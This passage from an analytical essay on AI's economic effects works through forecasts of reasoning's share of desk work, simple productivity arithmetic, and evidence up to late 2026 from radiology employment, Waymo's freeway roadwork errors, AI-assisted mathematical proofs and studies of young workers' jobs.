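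The acceleration also shows that a warning sign can easily pass unnoticed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts vary widely, partly because they concern different events. In May 2023, Hinton estimated that artificial general intelligence was five to 20 years away, which would mean between 2028 and 2043. He gave this estimate after suddenly changing his mind about whether AI would become more intelligent than people.

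Researchers have also forecast narrower milestones. In a survey that EconoTimes describes, about 40 per cent of researchers who actively use AI expected models to carry out entire research projects without human direction by 2030. Even if they are right, a system that can complete a computer science research project may be worse at family law than a good family lawyer.

Neither date is a forecast of economic growth. Large economic effects could come well before general reasoning if AI took over most occupations first, or well after it if firms adopted AI slowly. Forecasting the date of transformative impact therefore also requires assumptions about adoption, investment and weak links.

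### One forecast with two reasoning shares

A simple forecast shows how much the reasoning share matters compared with other inputs. Suppose an analyst wants to know how much AI that answers without written steps could raise American output over ten years. By the estimates of Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, purely digital desk work takes up 48.9 of every 100 working hours. The analyst tries two reasoning shares, using the middle rows of the earlier calculation for all work:

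- **Low:** a quarter of contextual judgement and all expert work need deliberation. This is 11.2 hours, or 23 per cent of desk work, and leaves 37.7 hours within reach of AI.
- **High:** a tenth of procedural work, three quarters of contextual judgement and all expert work need it. This is 26.8 hours, or 55 per cent of desk work, and leaves 22.1 hours.

The analyst assumes that pattern completion can handle exactly the desk work that people do by recognition, which is convenient but surely wrong for some tasks. Workers use AI for half of the work within its reach, they can move to other jobs, and the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. If *h* is the share of hours within reach, *a* the share of that work done with AI and *c* the proportion of time saved, output is multiplied by

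1 / (1 − *h* × *a* × *c*).

The GDPval figures suggest a range for *c*. Reviewing all of GPT-5's work and redoing the failures cut the time a professional needed by about 11 per cent. If every attempt had been good enough but still needed a review, the saving would have been 72 per cent. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so this range is only a plausible one for AI that answers directly.

| | AI saves 11% of the time | AI saves 72% of the time |
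|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning share (23% of desk work) | +2.1% | +15.7% |
| High reasoning share (55% of desk work) | +1.2% | +8.6% |

Using the high reasoning share instead of the low one cuts the gain by a little under half, while using the smaller time saving instead of the larger one cuts it by about 86 per cent. The time saved per task, after checking and corrections, is therefore the more important input, and it is also easier to measure. Adoption matters about as much as the reasoning share, since halving it would roughly halve every figure in the table.

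If AI could also reason through the rest of the desk work, with the same adoption and the larger saving, the gain would be about 21 per cent whatever the reasoning share. Reasoning would add almost 13 percentage points of that in the high-share case but fewer than six in the low-share case. Spread over ten years, a 21 per cent gain adds only about two percentage points to annual growth. No reasoning share produces a transformative impact in this forecast, because nothing in it sustains the extra growth after adoption ends.

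That would require a lasting effect on investment or research. If AI permanently raised annual growth by one percentage point, output would be 22 per cent higher after 20 years, more than the best case for desk work, and the gap would keep widening. To forecast this, an analyst most needs to know how fast ideas get harder to find and how far research can go without more experiments. These matter much more than the share of all work that needs deliberate reasoning.

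## Checking the estimates against events up to December 2026

Some predictions about AI are easy to check because they have a deadline. In 1965, Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, and by 1985 he was clearly wrong. Most estimates of how much work needs reasoning have no deadline. To test one, an analyst has to write down what should have happened by now if it were right, choose an observation that would show it, and list what else could explain that observation.

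An observation is strong evidence for a hypothesis only if it is much likelier under that hypothesis than under the alternative. Suppose someone wants to know whether AI can read scans as well as radiologists, and learns that there are more radiologists than ten years ago. Suppose also that this increase had a 60 per cent chance of happening if AI reads scans worse than radiologists, and a 50 per cent chance if it reads them as well, since patients are getting older either way. Someone who began with even odds should now put the chance that AI reads scans worse at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55 per cent. With these invented figures, the increase in radiologists is very weak evidence about how well AI reads scans.

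### Proofs before roadworks

Ng's one-second rule and Constantin's early essays suggested an order of events. AI would take over effortless work first, and hard reasoning much later.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is "NP-hard", meaning computer scientists expect no fast way to do it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, so it is hard to describe as the completion of a familiar pattern.

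On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes lie below a given number, and the hypothesis sets a tight limit on how far that estimate can be from the true count. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs.

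Both proofs came from systems that work in steps, so neither shows what direct answers can achieve. Alpöge also played a large part in his proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So the proof doesn't show that AI can run a research programme alone. But we can no longer expect hard reasoning to be the last kind of work machines manage, because they still can't do a great deal of work that people find effortless.

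Driving is the clearest example. Practised drivers do most of it with little thought, but machines do it only in some places. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), and operates in 15 American cities, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). By the company's own calculation, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over 270 million driverless miles than comparable human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found lower crash rates, by 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

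Waymo's cars have repeatedly made mistakes at freeway roadworks, even though freeways have no pedestrians or traffic lights. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the American road safety agency, records that several cars drove past signs closing a ramp in Phoenix in April. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction near San Francisco. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given more weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted its freeway driving and had updated all the affected cars by 29 June.

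On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another closure, near Burlingame. Another Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred the company from freeways until it can show that its cars respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas.

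A limit of ability led to the legal bar. Waymo itself had taken its cars off freeways in May, and they repeated the mistake after the repair. It is less clear which ability the cars lack. Drivers recognise a row of cones at a glance, so missing one is a failure of recognition. But every closure has its own layout, and weighing that against a swerving lorry may take something closer to reasoning. Part of Waymo's remedy was more help from remote staff, so people still supply some of the judgement. Experimenters can switch off a language model's reasoning mode to find out how much it matters, but the cars run a specialised driving system that doesn't allow this test.

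The first half of the expected order has matched events better than the second. AI could recognise faces, and Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver, years before any system proved a famous conjecture. Neither the expected order nor its reverse, Moravec's paradox, fits all of the events.

The harm an error can do seems to explain more. Lean can reject a thousand false proofs from a model without harm to anyone, while a self-driving car that misjudges one closed lane may kill a road worker. This explanation is weaker for having been proposed after the events. A fair test would be whether AI's next large advances come in work that a program can check, such as proving that software has no faults, before they come in legal argument or nursing.

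### Radiologists after ten years

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. His statement contains two predictions, one about reading images and one about demand for radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton said in 2025 he had been speaking purely about image analysis. But his advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if the second prediction was also right.

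The prediction about images was at least partly right. Chicago Booth Review reports that the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the US regulator has cleared. Their uses include spotting possible tumours, flagging urgent scans, measuring organs and helping to draft reports. Each product does a narrow job, and clearance does not mean that it outperforms a radiologist. Most of the tools that read images do so without writing out steps, so radiology is one of the longest trials of pattern completion in skilled work.

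The prediction about jobs was wrong. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, and a fifth of them had been open for more than 60 days.

The figures don't show how much work AI has saved radiologists. If the number of scans rose by 30 per cent and the number of radiologists rose by 10 per cent, each radiologist would be reading 18 per cent more scans (1.3 / 1.1), and AI might account for all of that increase or none of it. Measuring the saving requires comparing the number of scans per radiologist with and without the AI tools.

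Some tools may even slow radiologists down. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that detection and triage programs can do this because radiologists have to work out which alerts are false (quoted in Imaging Technology News, *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026). The arithmetic of screening makes this likely. In a hypothetical example, a program checks 1,000 scans, six of which show cancer. It flags 90 per cent of the cancers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the healthy scans. The radiologist gets about 55 alerts, about 50 of which are false.

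Other limits would remain even if the program never made a mistake. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Nobody has settled who would be responsible when an AI system misses a cancer. Hospitals mostly adopt the tools that insurers will pay for, according to a report from MedScout, a company that sells market data, described in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026). According to the same report, hospitals short of radiologists are buying AI to get through more scans, not to replace radiologists.

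An analyst can separate these limits by asking what would change if one of them disappeared:

| Limit | What holds AI back | What an analyst could look at |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | False alarms, missed findings, and work other than reading scans | Results on the same unselected scans, with AI alone and with a radiologist |
| Law | The rule that a physician must do the final reading | Countries or insurers without such a rule |
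| Liability | Uncertainty about who pays for a missed diagnosis | Whether AI reads alone once a manufacturer or insurer accepts the risk |
| Organisation | Payment rules, old software, and the way a hospital divides up work | Hospitals that have the same tool but use it differently |

If radiologists in places without the final-reading rule were losing work to AI, the rule would be protecting jobs elsewhere. If they were not, ability or organisation would be the better explanation. Pay may change before employment does. The breast radiologist Wendie Berg has suggested AI that reads mammograms on its own could bring "dramatic shifts in compensation", because employers now pay many of her colleagues mainly by how much work they do (Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026)).

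### Productivity and unemployment

American productivity and unemployment figures from late 2026 do not look like the start of an industrial revolution. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, according to HRD America's account of the official jobs report (December 2026).

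But they are also a poor test of the more modest forecasts. The table spreads several ten-year estimates evenly over the decade and adds them to 1.9 per cent, the average growth in output per hour that Erdil and Barnett give for 1988 to 2022. (Two of the estimates are for total factor productivity, which usually raises output per hour by somewhat more.)

| Estimate | Gain over ten years | Implied yearly growth in output per hour |
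|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% | 2.0% |
| Desk work, high reasoning share and small time saving | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 6.8% | 2.6% |
| Desk work, low reasoning share and large time saving | 15.7% | 3.4% |

The official figure of 2.1 per cent is closest to the two lowest estimates, but productivity growth often moves by a percentage point from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI. If its standard deviation is one point and each year is independent, the average of *n* years has a standard error of 1/√*n* points. Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's differ by about 0.6 points a year, so that gap would reach two standard errors only after about 11 years of data. Gains from AI may also arrive late in the decade instead of evenly. One year of data can therefore rule out little except explosive growth so far.

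Spending on AI can also raise output before AI does any useful work. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is not larger because most of the money goes on imports. Construction would have added this much even if the finished data centres stood idle, so an analyst should subtract it before crediting AI with faster growth. Furman called the signs of real productivity gains "debatable and not large".

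In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years, according to Chicago Booth Review. An unemployment rate of 4.0 per cent a year and a half later does not support his warning, but the five years run until 2030. Because he was talking about entry-level jobs, it also makes sense to look at young workers separately, since changes in their employment would barely affect the national average.

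### Evidence on young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The result accounts for shocks that hit a whole firm and survived the exclusion of technology companies and jobs that can be done from home, which makes it harder to attribute the fall to a slump in the technology industry. The losses were also concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting workers, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

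A loss of that size can be hard to see in an occupation's total employment. If people aged 22 to 25 held 8 per cent of the jobs in an occupation and 16 per cent of those jobs were lost, total employment would fall by only 1.3 per cent.

This may partly explain why Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found no detectable effect on employment. They work for the investment company Apollo and compared 321 whole occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Claude. They did find that real wage growth was 6.7 per cent lower after 2023 in heavily exposed occupations, whereas the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found that employers adjusted mainly through jobs and hardly through pay. Edlich and Slok's pay result is concentrated among the lowest earners, which is odd because Claude's users are mostly in well-paid office work.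 The result may depend on a small number of low-paid occupations, so the payroll study is the stronger evidence.

Government figures on new graduates help reconcile the findings about pay. *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper of September 2026, found that graduates with the most exposed degrees were five percentage points less likely to have a job at first, and earned 13 per cent less. Part of the drop in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying industries. Pay in the exposed occupations can therefore stay level while people who fail to get into them earn less elsewhere.

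None of these studies isolates the effect of AI's reasoning, because by 2025 workers had access to models with and without it. The pattern by age is still informative, because trainees deliberate over much of the work that experienced colleagues do by recognition. If AI is replacing trainees first, it is taking over deliberate work that somebody has written down before it takes over recognition that exists only in people's heads. That would be further evidence against the idea that AI replaces effortless work first. But employers might find it easier not to hire a beginner than to dismiss an experienced worker, in which case they would cut the same jobs whichever kind of work AI did better.

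Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, track AI-related job loss through unemployment insurance claims. These claims appear quickly and come from people who have actually lost jobs. But graduates who have never been hired usually can't claim, so the tracker could miss much of the effect that the payroll and Census studies found.

### Why strong reasoning has had modest effects

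AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet American productivity is growing at close to its usual rate. At least three explanations are possible, and they have different implications for how much reasoning matters.

Slow adoption is the simplest explanation. Bick and colleagues found that, for most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do them use AI. The productivity figure also covers July to September, before either proof appeared. However, Chicago Booth Review cites research showing that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Both findings can be true, since someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user. If slow adoption is the explanation, no estimate of the reasoning share has yet been tested in the economy.

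The slowest steps in a job would limit output even if everybody used AI. Radiologists check what they see against a patient's history, decide how urgent it is, talk to other doctors and sign the report, so a faster first look at the scan still leaves most of the job to do. If this explanation is right, pay should rise for people who do the remaining tasks. Radiologists' pay has been rising, although an ageing population and a shortage of doctors would raise it too. It would also mean that the share of all work that needs reasoning matters less than whether the slowest step needs it.

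The third possibility is that AI lacks some ability other than reasoning. Waymo's cars driving into roadworks is good evidence for this. Slow adoption can't explain those errors, because the company owns its cars and wants to use them everywhere. The missing ability could be reliability, learning on the job or physical skill. If so, dividing work into recognition and reasoning leaves out the distinction that matters most for AI's economic effects.

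The explanations predict different things for the next few years:

| | Slow adoption | Weak links | A missing ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms that already use AI heavily** | They pull ahead of competitors, even with today's models | They gain little until they speed up or remove the slowest step | They keep spending much of their time on checking and correction |
| **A model that reasons better** | It changes little until more people use it | It helps only where reasoning is the slowest step | It helps only if it also improves the missing ability |
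| **National productivity** | It rises gradually as use spreads | It stays modest, then rises quickly once the last slow steps go | It rises in one kind of work at a time, as the ability arrives |

What we should expect to see also depends on which ability AI is missing. If it is reliability, we should see firms begin to drop human review as error rates fall, and Waymo return to freeways and stay there. If it is learning on the job, AI should do well in its first week at a firm but no better in its fiftieth, while a new employee improves and overtakes it. If it is physical skill, desk work should speed up while construction and nursing do not, and spending should shift towards construction and nursing.

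A single firm's records could show what limits the gains from reasoning models sooner than national statistics will. Suppose an insurer gives every claims handler a reasoning model, and a year later each handler settles only 5 per cent more claims. If the model has been used on only a tenth of the files, the problem is low adoption. If it has been used on nearly all of them and its drafts are sound, but the files then wait three weeks for a police report, that wait is limiting the gains. If handlers are rewriting a third of the drafts, the insurer should look at what the corrections have in common. Mistakes in working out who caused a collision would suggest that the model's reasoning is the problem, while misread photographs or forgotten office rules would suggest other weaknesses.
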